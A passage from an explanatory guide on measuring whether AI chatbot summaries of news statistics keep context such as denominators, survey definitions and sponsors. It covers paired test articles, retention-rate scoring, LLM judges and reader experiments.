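In the denominator pair, 16 out of 26 still rounds to 62%, so the headline and first sentence can stay the same. But the margin of sampling error grows from about ±6.5 points to about ±19, so the true figure could be anywhere between 43% and 81%. Even if the sample is random, 26 people are too few to establish the headline's claim that "most" gig workers have worked while ill.

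The two versions in the category boundary pair differ by a single word. If the survey excluded people who only sell second-hand goods, its definition is closer to what most readers assume, so a summary can leave it out without misleading them much.

In the sponsor pair, the insurer is more important to name because it benefits from the result, but a model might name the statistics office more often because an official source makes a sentence sound authoritative. That would suggest that the model mentions sponsors to add credibility rather than to warn readers. This pair is also the least realistic, because a national statistics office would be unlikely to rely on an opt-in panel. A university might be more believable in its place.

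The procedure for each pair is the same:

1. Change the fact everywhere it appears, and leave every other word alone. An article that says "26" in one place and "212" in another tests how a model handles contradictions.
2. Write a separate answer key for each version, because the grade may change along with the fact. The definition is material when it includes second-hand sellers and probably minor when it doesn't.
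3. Request the same number of summaries of each version, with the same instruction and length, and start a new chat each time.
4. Compare how often the summaries mention the item.

If a model gives the denominator in 36 of 40 summaries of the 26-person version but only 20 of 40 of the 212-person version, it is responding to the size of the group. A rate of 20 of 40 for both versions would show no such response. A model that gives the denominator every time also shows no difference between the versions, but it has kept everything the reader needs, so the tester should report both rates and not just the gap. The tester should also decide in advance how to treat a summary that says "a small survey" or leaves out the 62%, since both are sensible responses to a sample of 26.

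The rates will differ a little by chance. The tester can measure how much by requesting two batches of summaries of the unchanged article and comparing their rates, much as Lee and colleagues had models reread the originals.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used the same basic design on real documents. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and had four models summarise both versions under six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Unlike in that study, where a fair model should treat both versions alike, a good summariser of statistics should treat the two versions of an article differently.

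Rickman's checks are worth copying. A model made the gender swaps, so Rickman compared the sentence and word counts of each pair and discarded any that did not match. Rickman also removed records in which a swap would make no sense, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and dropped a scoring tool that gave different scores to originals that differed only in gender. For the survey article, the equivalent check is whether the scorer, human or automated, recognises "26 people" as readily as "212 people". *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) also edits source facts, but it does so to score an existing summary, whereas the paired design needs new summaries of each version.

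### Moving the methods to the top

Another pair of versions tests whether summaries drop context because of its position in the article. The same sentences about methods come at the end of one version and at the top of the other. In the invented article, the tester can move the first sentence to the end and change "a new survey" to "the new survey". The article would then open with the 1,204 adults, continue with the 212 gig workers, the definition and the insurer, and close with the 62%.

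A five-sentence article is too short to test properly whether position matters, because a model is unlikely to miss the end of it. The tester should add several paragraphs of quotes and reaction between the headline figure and the methods, and use the same paragraphs in both versions. If summaries keep more context when the methods come first, reporters could help by moving the methods up. If summaries keep the same amount either way, the model gives this kind of fact low priority wherever it appears.

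### Supplying the article or letting the model search

In the tests so far, the tester supplies the article. When a chatbot searches the web instead, it may drop the context or may never have read it.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett separated the two in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). They had models search the web and write reports on 61 research questions. They then gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited, turned off web search and asked for the report again. In both settings they also tried adding instructions to state the conditions behind each result and not to generalise beyond them. The table shows the share of main claims that were materially stronger or broader than the cited documents supported.

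| Model | Search | Search and instructions | Full documents | Full documents and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

The two changes had a larger effect together than either had alone. This makes sense, because a model can't report a limitation that wasn't in the text it received. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise relied on search excerpts, typically 585 characters long. Sonnet 5 opened 2%, but its search tool doesn't show how much text it supplies, so the model may have received more of each page than that figure suggests.

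The reports based on full documents were longer, which may have affected the results, but length can't be the main explanation. Luna's reports were 1.6 times the original length with documents alone and 1.4 times with documents and instructions, yet the reports with instructions had about half as many overstated claims. The exact percentages are less certain because an LLM judge scored the claims, and on a sample of 73 claims, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material overstatement.

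A tester can adapt the design by asking a chatbot how many gig workers work while ill, saving every page it cites, and then supplying those pages in full. This requires real articles, since the invented article isn't on the web and nobody should put it there. Each answer also needs its own answer key, because the chatbot may cite different pages each time. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked GPT-5.4 the same health questions three times and found that the pages cited in any two answers overlapped by 17% to 18%.

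### Consumer apps and programmatic access

Researchers usually send prompts through an *API*, an interface that lets a program query a model directly. Using one is quicker than typing into a chatbot and gives more control over the settings, but most people use a chatbot app.

A chatbot app and its API can give different results. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and agreement between repeated answers was 2.1 points higher. Changing the API's settings and adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions did not reliably close the gap. None of the benchmarks involved summarising news, so the gap could be larger or smaller for whether summaries keep a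 statistic's sample, denominator and definition.

Length is one likely problem. In the study by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API. GPT-5.4's averages were much closer, at 451 and 425, and several differences in style reversed. A correction worked out for one model may therefore be wrong for the next.

A tester who wants to know what the public sees should run at least part of the test in the apps. Wang and colleagues used a good set of controls. They opened a new chat for every prompt, turned off memory and chat history, and used the same subscription tier for all accounts on a given service. They sent the app and API requests within seconds of each other and ran every prompt five times. They also turned off web search where they could. Gemini's app did not allow this, so they added an instruction not to search.

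### Keeping the test manageable

Testing every combination on a single article would take 400 summaries per model, with five versions of the article (the original, three with a changed fact and one with the methods moved), four lengths, four instructions and five runs of each combination. To reduce this to 120, the tester can run every length and instruction on the original (80 summaries) and test the other four versions only at 50 words, with the plain request and the explicit list (40 more). But five runs are too few to judge one pair, since a difference between two mentions out of five and four out of five could easily be chance. Writing similar pairs for many articles is better than running one pair 100 times, because the results will then apply to topics other than gig workers.

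For every summary, the tester should record:

- the exact model version, if the company discloses it, and the date
- whether the request went through an app or the API, and the subscription tier
- the temperature, reasoning level and any system instructions, or a note that the app hides them
- whether web search and memory were on
- the full prompt, the article version, the run number and the actual word count

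The date matters because companies often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. Results for the plain request may go out of date fastest. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, success fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share of stated requirements with a drop that large.

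A new test should include the leading public models, which in early December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. It should also include the default models in the free apps, because most readers will get those.

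## Scoring what each summary kept

The tester now has an answer key and a pile of summaries, and has to decide which context items each summary kept. Take this invented summary of the invented survey article:

> A survey of 1,204 people found that 62% of workers had worked while ill.

Both numbers come from the article, but the 62% describes 212 gig workers, not workers in general. The summary leaves out the definition of gig work and the insurer that paid for the survey.

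### Matching the numbers

The simplest automatic check lists the numbers in a summary and searches for each one in the article. The invented summary passes because 62 and 1,204 both appear in the article. ChatGPT's misleading sentence about the 219 extreme weather events would pass too.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) describe a more careful version in *CHI*. One of the three parts of their Composite Hallucination Index (CHI) scores quantities. Software extracts the numbers from the article, a human-written reference summary and the summary under test. Two numbers match if they are equal, within 5% of each other, linked by arithmetic in the source (such as two quarters' revenue and the half-year total), or different ways of writing the same date.

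The software also records the noun phrase that each number belongs to, which could expose a figure attached to the wrong noun. But the index uses the phrase only to choose between several possible matches for a number. Only one figure in the article matches 62%, so the score is the same whether the summary says "workers" or "gig workers".

To see the effect, suppose the reference is the 20-word summary from earlier, which gives the 62% and the 212. The article has four figures: 62%, 1,204, 212 and 131. The index then combines five terms:

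| Term | What it should measure | Value for the invented summary |
|---|---|---|
| a | Overlap between the summary and the reference | 0.50 |
| b | Overlap between all three texts | 0.375 |
| c | Overlap between the summary and the article | 0.67 |
| d | Share of the summary's numbers with no match | 0 |
| f | Numbers lost from the reference | 0.25 |

quantity score = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ + eᶠ)

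The score is 0.42. A corrected version, "A survey of 1,204 people found that 62% of the gig workers among them had worked while ill", gets the same score because it contains the same two numbers.

The score is also hard to interpret for other reasons. A summary with exactly the two numbers in the reference would score only 0.51, partly because the last term, as printed, rises as the summary keeps more of the reference's numbers, when it should fall. The 5% tolerance would also count 65% as a match for 62%. Across 16 older summarisation systems, the quantity score correlated with human ratings at 0.39 for system averages but only 0.08 for individual summaries.

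Number matching can also produce false matches. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared humanitarian agencies' disaster reports with reports that AI models had written from social media posts. Software searched each day's posts for the agencies' official figures. Kumar checked 25 of the matches by hand, and 21 were coincidences, in which the same number described something else. For figures in the AI reports, 24 of 25 matches were genuine, because the models had taken their figures from those posts. A model that summarises an article also takes its numbers from the source, so coincidences should be rare in this test. The bigger risk is that the summary attaches a number from the article to the wrong noun.

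### Checking faithfulness

A faithfulness check should be better at catching a statistic applied to the wrong group. It tests whether the article entails each sentence of the summary, and a finding about gig workers does not entail a claim about workers in general.

The summary might still pass, because the sentence can be read another way. Someone who has just read the article may take "workers" to mean the workers in the survey, who all did gig work. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call a summary ambiguous when two sensible readings lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness, and they list 16 types of ambiguity. They would set such summaries aside before scoring faithfulness. That is fair to the model, but a test of lost context should be stricter. People read summaries instead of the article, and without it they would have no reason to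 think "workers" meant gig workers, so the scorer should interpret the summary as they would.

Checks may also be too lenient because developers grade them against human labels. Most collections of labelled summaries have a rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. To test whether people had followed this rule in four such collections, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge each sentence separately. Among the summaries that people had labelled faithful, the share with a sentence that all five models rejected ranged from 2% to 40%. A reviewer checked 78 of the rejected sentences against their sources and found 61 unfaithful. People seem to have judged many summaries by their typical sentence, so a check that agrees closely with their labels may pass a summary with one unfaithful sentence.

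Even a perfect faithfulness check can't detect that the insurer is missing, because the summary contains no claim about a sponsor to test. In an example from Katwe and colleagues, a source reports a bank's revenue, its interest income and $1.5 billion set aside for bad loans because of recession fears. A summary with only the first two facts gets a perfect score from MiniCheck, a fact-checking model. Leaving things out can even help a summary pass, since "Some people have worked while ill" is entirely faithful to the gig-work article.

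### Five labels and the retention rate

To find omissions, the scorer has to start from the answer key and look for each item in the summary. Five labels cover the possible results:

- *Kept*: the summary gives the item accurately, in any wording.
- *Vague*: the summary hints at the item without the detail a reader needs, as in "a small group of gig workers" for the 212.
- *Dropped*: the summary has nothing about the item.
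- *Misattached*: the summary joins a correct figure to the wrong denominator, group or definition, as in "62% of workers".
- *Invented*: the summary supplies an item that the key marks "not available", such as interview dates.

These labels give the retention rate:

retention rate = kept / (kept + vague + dropped + misattached)

Invented items don't enter the formula because they were never available, so the tester should report them separately. The tester should also skip the row for any statistic the summary leaves out.

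Counting vague items as not kept is strict. "A small group of gig workers" is still a warning that the sample was small, and arguably more useful to some readers than "212". The tester can also calculate the rate with vague items counted as kept, and report both rates.

The "invented" label also needs a rule for facts that are true but absent from the article. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has a separate category for summary sentences that the source supports only with the help of outside knowledge. In one example, the article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament, which follows only if the reader knows that the winner is given a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences in the paper's collection were of this kind. The scorer should label interview dates in a summary of the gig-work article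 as invented, but note whether the original survey report confirms them, because correct dates from the model's training data are a much smaller fault than made-up ones.

### Asking questions and testing entailment

One way to assign the labels is to write a question about each item in the key and have a language model answer it from the summary. The model must not see the article, or it may use it to fill gaps in the summary. The questions must not reveal the answers, so "Who commissioned the survey?" is better than "Did an insurer commission the survey?"

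Another way is to turn each item into a sentence, such as "An insurer that sells sick-pay cover commissioned the survey", and test whether the summary entails it. This is the faithfulness check in reverse. For the invented summary, the two methods give these results:

| Context item | Question | Answer from the summary | Does the summary entail the item? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Which group is the 62% a share of? | Workers | No | Misattached |
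| Category boundary | How did the survey define that group? | None | No | Dropped |
| Sponsor | Who commissioned the survey? | None | No | Dropped |
| How respondents were chosen | How did the researchers find people? | None | No | Dropped |
| Population | Whom does the 62% describe? | Workers | No | Misattached |
| Total sample size | How many people did they survey? | 1,204 | Yes, if "people" can mean "adults" | Kept |

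The summary keeps one of six available items, a retention rate of 17%. That item, the total sample size, is minor, and the summary drops all three material ones. Both misattached labels come from the word "workers", so a tester who also counts errors should count them as one.

The tester learns more from questions than from entailment here. An entailment test gives the same "no" for a missing sponsor and a wrong denominator, but the answer "workers" to a question about the denominator shows what went wrong. Entailment can also be too strict, because "1,204 people" does not entail "1,204 adults".

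*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compared automated versions of both methods with a single request to a language model to list the covered and missing facts. Its score, like the retention rate, is the number of covered facts divided by covered plus missing facts. The single request worked surprisingly well, but its results were less robust and less detailed. The tests used answers to questions whose sources contradict one another, which is quite a different task from summarising one news story.

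Their software also had no answer key, so it had to extract the facts and select the relevant ones itself. In the entailment version, it compared the facts in the sources with one another and with those in the answer. By their formula, 30 facts in the sources and 4 in the answer require 1,110 comparisons, while the gig-work article needs six with an answer key.

### What LLM judges miss

The quickest method is to give an LLM judge the article and the summary and ask whether anything is missing. The best evidence that this fails comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes like those AI scribes draft from patient consultations. They built about 500 pairs of notes that were identical except that one note had a fact removed, added or changed. Eight judge designs then read the transcripts and scored the notes.

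When the error was an added or changed fact, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When the error was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the request, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically made the judges more or less likely to fault notes overall, but not usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

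The judges improved when they had specific facts to look for. In one version, software listed the facts in the transcript and checked each one against the note. This version flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of notes without one. A single prompt with the same two steps flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. The list of facts accounted for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest.

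Even the better version missed most of the incomplete notes. Judging a news summary against an answer key for the article should be easier, because a person has already listed the facts and the summary is short. About a third of the facts in the clinical notes also appeared more than once, and neither version worked when a second mention remained. A 50-word summary has little room for repetition. Nobody seems to have measured how well judges apply an answer key to news statistics, though, so the tester has to measure it.

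*AbsenceBench* (2025) suggests why a list helps. Models were poor at spotting text removed from a document, and did worse when less text was missing. They improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. The proposed explanation is that a model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is absent. Each line of an answer key may help in the same way as a placeholder.

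A rubric, which is a written list of what to score and how, is another way to give a judge something definite. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, used one to score 30 reports that GPT-5-mini had written about racial disparities in Californian prison sentences, for lawyers to use in court. The model received the results of the statistical tests along with the sample sizes and confidence intervals. People with university training in statistics scored the reports from 0 to 1, and so did GPT-5-mini, 15 times for each report. The average scores included these:

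| Rubric item | GPT-5-mini as judge | Human scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size, for the odds ratio and relative risk | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Sample size, for the chi-square test | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Confidence interval of the odds ratio | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| p-value | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Limitations of the dataset | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Both kinds of scorer gave sample size the lowest marks in the rubric. That item covered size, balance and representativeness together, so a score of 0.49 can't show which of the three was missing. The reports often gave the size of each group without explaining what a small or lopsided group meant for the result, so the score doesn't mean that they left out half the sample sizes. In a test of retention, each line of the rubric should cover one fact.

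The last row shows that repeating a judgement is not enough to establish that it is reliable. The judge's 15 scores for the dataset's limitations barely varied (the average standard deviation was 0.01), but they averaged 0.19 below the human scores.

### Human coding and agreement

Human coding is slow, but the tester needs some of it to check whether faster methods work. People tend to agree more about whether a summary contains a given fact than about whether a sentence is faithful to its source. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three people judged whether each key fact followed from each summary and whether each summary sentence was faithful. Their agreement was 0.79 for key facts and 0.58 for faithfulness (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). For news, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.67.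 The coders also saw a model's suggested answer for every key fact, which probably made their answers more alike.

Most disagreements will probably involve the "vague" label. In *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), another medical study, two doctors judged whether a summary stated a sentence from a patient's record directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They disagreed on 57 of 300 sentences, and 33 of those disagreements were between "indirectly" and "left out". A codebook for the gig-work survey should therefore settle in advance whether "industry-funded research" counts as vague or as keeping the sponsor.

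Written rules also help with grading how much an omission matters. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade medical details by importance without a rubric, agreement was 0.18 on the same kind of scale. With a rubric it was 0.66, but that test used a different pair of models and a different set of details, so the rubric may not account for all of the increase.

Kumar labelled 100 items as absent, partial or present without seeing the labels from four LLM judges. The judges agreed with Kumar on 79% to 91% of the items. But Kumar had labelled 72 of the 100 items present, so a judge that always answered "present" would have agreed on 72%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

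Kumar had planned to accept a judge if agreement reached 0.7, but had not specified which agreement statistic to use. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on kappa. A tester should write down both the statistic and the threshold before looking at the results.

Agreement also depended on who wrote the report. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa was 0.76 on the agencies' reports but 0.47 on the AI-written ones, so a judge that works for journalists' summaries may not work for chatbot summaries. Min and colleagues also found that models are biased when they judge their own summaries. A tester who uses a Claude model to score Claude's summaries could mistake that bias for better retention.

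### Changing the article and measuring the summary's likelihood

*COVERAGE-TRACE* detects omissions using the probability that a language model assigns to a summary given the article, rather than by looking for the fact in the summary. Suppose a summary mentions the insurer. If someone edits the article to say that a supermarket chain commissioned the survey, the summary's probability falls. If the summary never mentions a sponsor, the edit should make little difference.

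The method first measures how likely the summary is, given the article:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Here *X* is the article and *S* is the summary, which has *T* tokens (words or parts of words). Each *p* is the model's probability for the next token *sₜ*, given the article and the summary so far. Dividing by *T* gives an average, so that long summaries don't look unlikely just because they are long.

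The tester then changes one fact to make an altered article, *X′*, leaves the summary alone, and measures it again:

change = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large change suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a small change suggests that it doesn't. The full method averages the change over up to three alterations, such as substituting a supermarket chain, a trade union and a charity. It then reverses the sign of the average, so a higher score means an omission is more likely.

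The test set had 80 pairs of summaries. In each pair, one summary included a fact that the other left out or made less specific. In one pair, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools", which would count as vague under the five labels. The sources were meeting transcripts rather than news articles.

The results are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Across four open models, *COVERAGE-TRACE* scored 0.764 to 0.825. The best of the other methods, a small entailment model that tested whether the summary entailed the fact, scored 0.640. When the researchers swapped the alterations between articles, *COVERAGE-TRACE*'s scores fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, so the signal depends on changing the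 right fact.

The score also depends on wording, because rewording the fact in the article without changing its meaning changed the summary's likelihood too. After subtracting that effect, the AUROC was only 0.591 to 0.624. This adjusted score used one alteration per fact and 76 of the pairs. Its AUROC was well below the 0.713 to 0.779 for unadjusted scores that also used one alteration per fact. A summary that describes the insurer in different words from the article could therefore be scored as if it had left the insurer out.

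For the 20 pairs that involved quantities, the single-alteration AUROC was 0.888, which is encouraging for statistics, but the set is very small. The method would also miss the error in the invented summary. Changing the 62% in the article would make "62% of workers" much less likely, so the figure would look covered even though it describes the wrong group.

Many chatbots don't provide their token probabilities, but the tester can score any chatbot's summary with an open model. For now, the method works best as a second opinion. If a judge labels the sponsor "kept" and changing the sponsor has no effect on the summary's likelihood, a person should check that summary.

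### Learning importance from earlier summaries

Writing an answer key for every article takes time, and a model could in principle learn which facts belong in a summary. *OmitEHR* does this for hospital records. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital stays, in each of which a clinician had summarised the patient's notes, and followed these steps:

1. GPT-5-mini labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the clinician's summary reflected it.
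2. A smaller model learned from those labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include.
3. For a new patient, that model picked the 100 sentences most likely to belong in a summary.
4. An LLM judge checked whether an AI-written summary covered each of them, and listed those it did not cover as possible omissions.

Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.64 per summary as clinically meaningful, compared with 3.32 when an LLM judged importance instead. The doctors did not read the full records to look for omissions that *OmitEHR* had missed, so the share of omissions it found is unknown.

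A news version could learn from the short summaries that journalists write for their own articles, but it would also learn their omissions. Sumner and colleagues found that only about one in ten news stories about health research named the funder. If journalists' summaries name the funder no more often, a model trained on them would learn to treat the sponsor as unnecessary, and it would pass the invented summary as complete even though it leaves out the insurer.

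Lin and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own labels, since clinicians' summaries may not contain everything important. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger set of notes, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. That is why they built their answer key from the transcripts.

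The approach could still save work on a long article by suggesting sentences for a person to consider for the answer key. Once there are enough answer keys, they would be better training data, because the people who wrote them chose the items based on what a reader needs.

### A recommended procedure

A tester who has three models each write 120 summaries of each of 50 articles, with six items in each article's key, has 108,000 labels to assign. At 20 seconds per label, that would take one person 600 hours. Most testers will need an LLM judge, but they should have it label one item at a time and measure how often it is wrong.

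1. **Write the codebook.** Define the five labels with examples of borderline cases, and have coders read each summary as someone who hasn't seen the article.
2. **Try it on people first.** Two people should label the same 100 items independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the codebook. If they can't agree on an item, a judge has no standard to meet.
3. **Question the judge about one item at a time.** Give it the summary, the item's exact words from the key, and the five labels. For every label except "dropped", require it to quote the words in the summary that support its choice. A simple text search can then confirm that those words are there.
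4. **Test the judge on known omissions.** Start with a summary that keeps all the material items, such as the 20-word one, and delete them one at a time. A judge that still labels the sponsor "kept" after the word "insurer's" has gone is not ready.
5. **Choose a judge from a different company than the summariser.** If the test covers models from all the leading companies, use two judges and compare their labels.
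6. **Have people code a sample of the judge's results.** For each summarising model, draw at random 100 items that the judge labelled "kept" and 100 that it labelled "vague", "dropped" or "misattached". Two people should label them without seeing the judge's labels or the name of the model.
7. **Work out the judge's error rates.** If people agree with 90 of the 100 "kept" labels, the judge is wrong about 10% of the items it calls kept, with a margin of about 6 points either way. A sample of 30 would leave a margin of about 11 points. Report the error rate for the other 100 separately, because the two kinds of mistake push the retention rate in opposite directions.
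8. **Draw a new sample after any change to the judge.** A prompt that the tester has adjusted to fit the first 200 items will look better on those items than on the rest.

The tester can later use the error rates from step 7 to correct the totals. If the judge's errors could account for the difference between two chatbots, people will have to code the material items themselves. For the invented survey, that means coding three items per summary instead of six.

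## Testing whether the omission misleads readers

A retention rate measures what a summary keeps, so it can't show what readers conclude. A summary could drop the insurer without changing what readers conclude about gig workers, or keep all three material items in a sentence so clumsy that readers skip the denominator. The answer key can't show this either, because graders who mark an item "material" are only making a prediction about a reasonable reader. IPSO made a similar prediction about the price of a petrol car, and a survey of actual readers contradicted it.

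### An experiment with four texts

To measure what readers conclude, the tester can recruit a few hundred people and give each of them one of four texts about the invented survey:

| Group | Text | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Article | The full invented article | How well people do with all the context |
| Summary | "A survey of 1,204 people found that 62% of workers had worked while ill." | What people conclude without the denominator |
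| Restored summary | "A survey of 1,204 people found that 62% of the 212 gig workers among them had worked while ill." | Whether the missing item corrects the conclusion |
| Padded summary | "A survey of 1,204 people, all of them questioned online, found that 62% of workers had worked while ill." | Whether five extra words of any kind would help |

Everyone then answers the same question, "Out of 100 adults, how many did gig work and worked while ill?" The correct answer for the invented article is 11, because 131 of the 1,204 adults did both. Someone who has read only "62% of workers" may well answer 62. A more careful reader might guess that 60 of every 100 adults have a job, take 62% of that and answer 37, which is still far too high.

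The question is flawed because it tells the summary group that the survey was about gig work. Before asking it, the tester should have people write one sentence on what the survey found, and not let them change it later. Coders who don't know which text each person read can then record which group that person thinks the 62% describes.

The restored summary also has to contain everything readers need to answer the question. They could not work out the 11 from the earlier 20-word summary, because it leaves out the 1,204. Other context items need other questions. For the category boundary, for example, the tester could ask, "Would someone whose only gig work was selling old clothes online count as a gig worker in this survey?"

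Software should assign people to the texts at random. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the full article would probably be more patient or better with numbers, and might answer 11 more often for that reason alone. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the texts. Each person should see only one version of an article, because someone who had read about the 212 gig workers in the full article would still remember them when reading the summary. The same person can read other articles, with the version chosen at random each time.

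### Scoring the gap

The simplest score is the distance between a person's answer and 11. An answer of 62 scores 51, and an answer of 5 scores 6. Suppose the average distance is 14 for the article group, 41 for the summary, 19 for the restored summary and 40 for the padded one. The summary added 27 points of error, and restoring the denominator removed 22 of them:

share repaired = (summary − restored) / (summary − article) = (41 − 19) / (41 − 14) = 81%

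The padded summary removed only one point, so the repair came from the denominator and not from the extra length.

The article group is a fairer baseline than a perfect score. Dividing 131 by 1,204 is awkward, and some people will skim the article, so the article group's average error won't be zero. A tester who compared the summary group with the correct answer would blame the summary for mistakes that readers of the article make too. Answers will probably cluster around a few values, such as 11 and 62, and an average hides this, so the tester should publish the full spread of answers as well as the average.

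People should then rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 10. The rating separates readers who were misled, such as someone who answers 62 with a confidence of 9, from readers who noticed that something was missing and gave 62 as a guess. The tester could count readers as misled if their answer is off by more than 20 points and their confidence is 7 or more, and should set those thresholds before seeing any answers. With about 90 people per group, a test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% misled to 30%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% with the same probability takes nearly 400 per group.

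The last question is how much people trust the finding, on a scale from 1 to 7. A good summary should produce about as much trust as the article does. If article readers average 4 because they know about the insurer and the opt-in panel, and summary readers average 5.5, the omissions have made the survey look more trustworthy than it is.

Outside an experiment, many people would never have read the article. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on social media in which people shared more than 75% of links without clicking on them. For those readers, a chatbot's summary replaces only a headline. A fifth group that sees only the headline "Most gig workers have worked while ill" would show whether the summary leaves them any worse informed than the headline does.

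### Whether readers use survey details

If readers ignore sample sizes and sponsors even when they see them, a summary might lose nothing by leaving them out. Survey researchers have partly tested whether readers ignore these details by describing invented polls to people and varying the details at random.

In *What Influences Trust in Survey Results?*, Stadtmüller and colleagues (2022) showed 3,313 online panel members four descriptions each of a survey about tax relief for commuters. People trusted the result more when the sample was larger and when the description called it representative, but these details had only a minor effect compared with readers' own characteristics. In *Trust in Survey Results*, Stefkovics and Kmetty (2025) repeated the experiment in the United States and Hungary and added a version about immigration. Larger samples raised trust in both countries and on both topics,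 and readers' own characteristics again explained more of the variation.

That supports the sceptic less than it seems to. Some people trust almost every survey and others trust almost none, which can account for most of the variation in the ratings even if both groups rate a survey lower for having a small sample.

In both studies, better-educated people gave more weight to the survey's methods. *Using Experimental Vignettes in Telephone Surveys* (Holbrook, Lavrakas and colleagues, 2025) analyses three experiments with about 2,100 people in Ohio. Interviewers read out a description of a poll on school funding, gun control or the state lottery, with randomly chosen details such as the number of respondents (1,000 or 2,000) and the participation rate (30% or 70%). People rated the more rigorous polls higher only when they were both able and motivated to use the information. The interviews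 date from 1997 and 2000, and people heard the details instead of reading them, so the result may not fully apply to a chatbot's answer on a phone.

The evidence on sponsors is mixed. Holbrook and colleagues review a 1998 study by Presser and others, who found that naming a sponsor with a position on the issue made a poll less credible in four of six cases. The insurer in the invented survey is a similar sponsor. Several other studies found that the source made no difference, although at least one of them, by Kuru and colleagues, varied the news channel that reported the poll (Fox News or MSNBC) rather than a sponsor with a stake in the result. Kuru and colleagues also found that a poll's credibility depended most on whether people already agreed with it.

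A 2024 study by Johnson and others, which Holbrook and colleagues also describe, found that giving people several details of a survey's method lowered their trust in it. The researchers suspected that the details had drawn attention to the survey's limitations. If so, the disclosure served its purpose, which is to let readers take those limitations into account.

So the sceptic is partly right about sample size, and perhaps about sponsors, since many readers make little use of them. But all these experiments measured trust or credibility, not understanding, and none seems to have varied the denominator, the definition or the margin of error on its own. A reader loses little by ignoring the sample size of 1,204, but one who doesn't know that the 62% describes gig workers has misunderstood the finding, however much they trust surveys.

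The four-text experiment tests the objection directly. If the sceptic is right, people will give the same answers whether they read the restored summary or the original. The tester should also record people's education and their views on sick pay before they read anything, because the restored denominator may help only some of them. Stefkovics and Kmetty used a short questionnaire on how comfortable people are with numbers, which would suit a question that requires arithmetic.

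### An experiment on purchase decisions

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on news statistics. The closest evidence is a shopping experiment in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. The paper originally tested only models, on summarising texts and fact-checking news. The researchers ran the shopping experiment because a peer reviewer objected that they had "never actually tested whether these content changes affect human decisions".

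According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. The researchers chose extreme cases, in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

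The university's article opens by saying that customers are "32% more likely" to buy after reading a chatbot's summary, and the abstract of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* gives the same figure. But a rise from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase 62% more likely. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* correctly gives the gap in percentage points. The university's article mentions the choice of extreme cases only further down, so a summary of its opening sentence would omit the most important condition.

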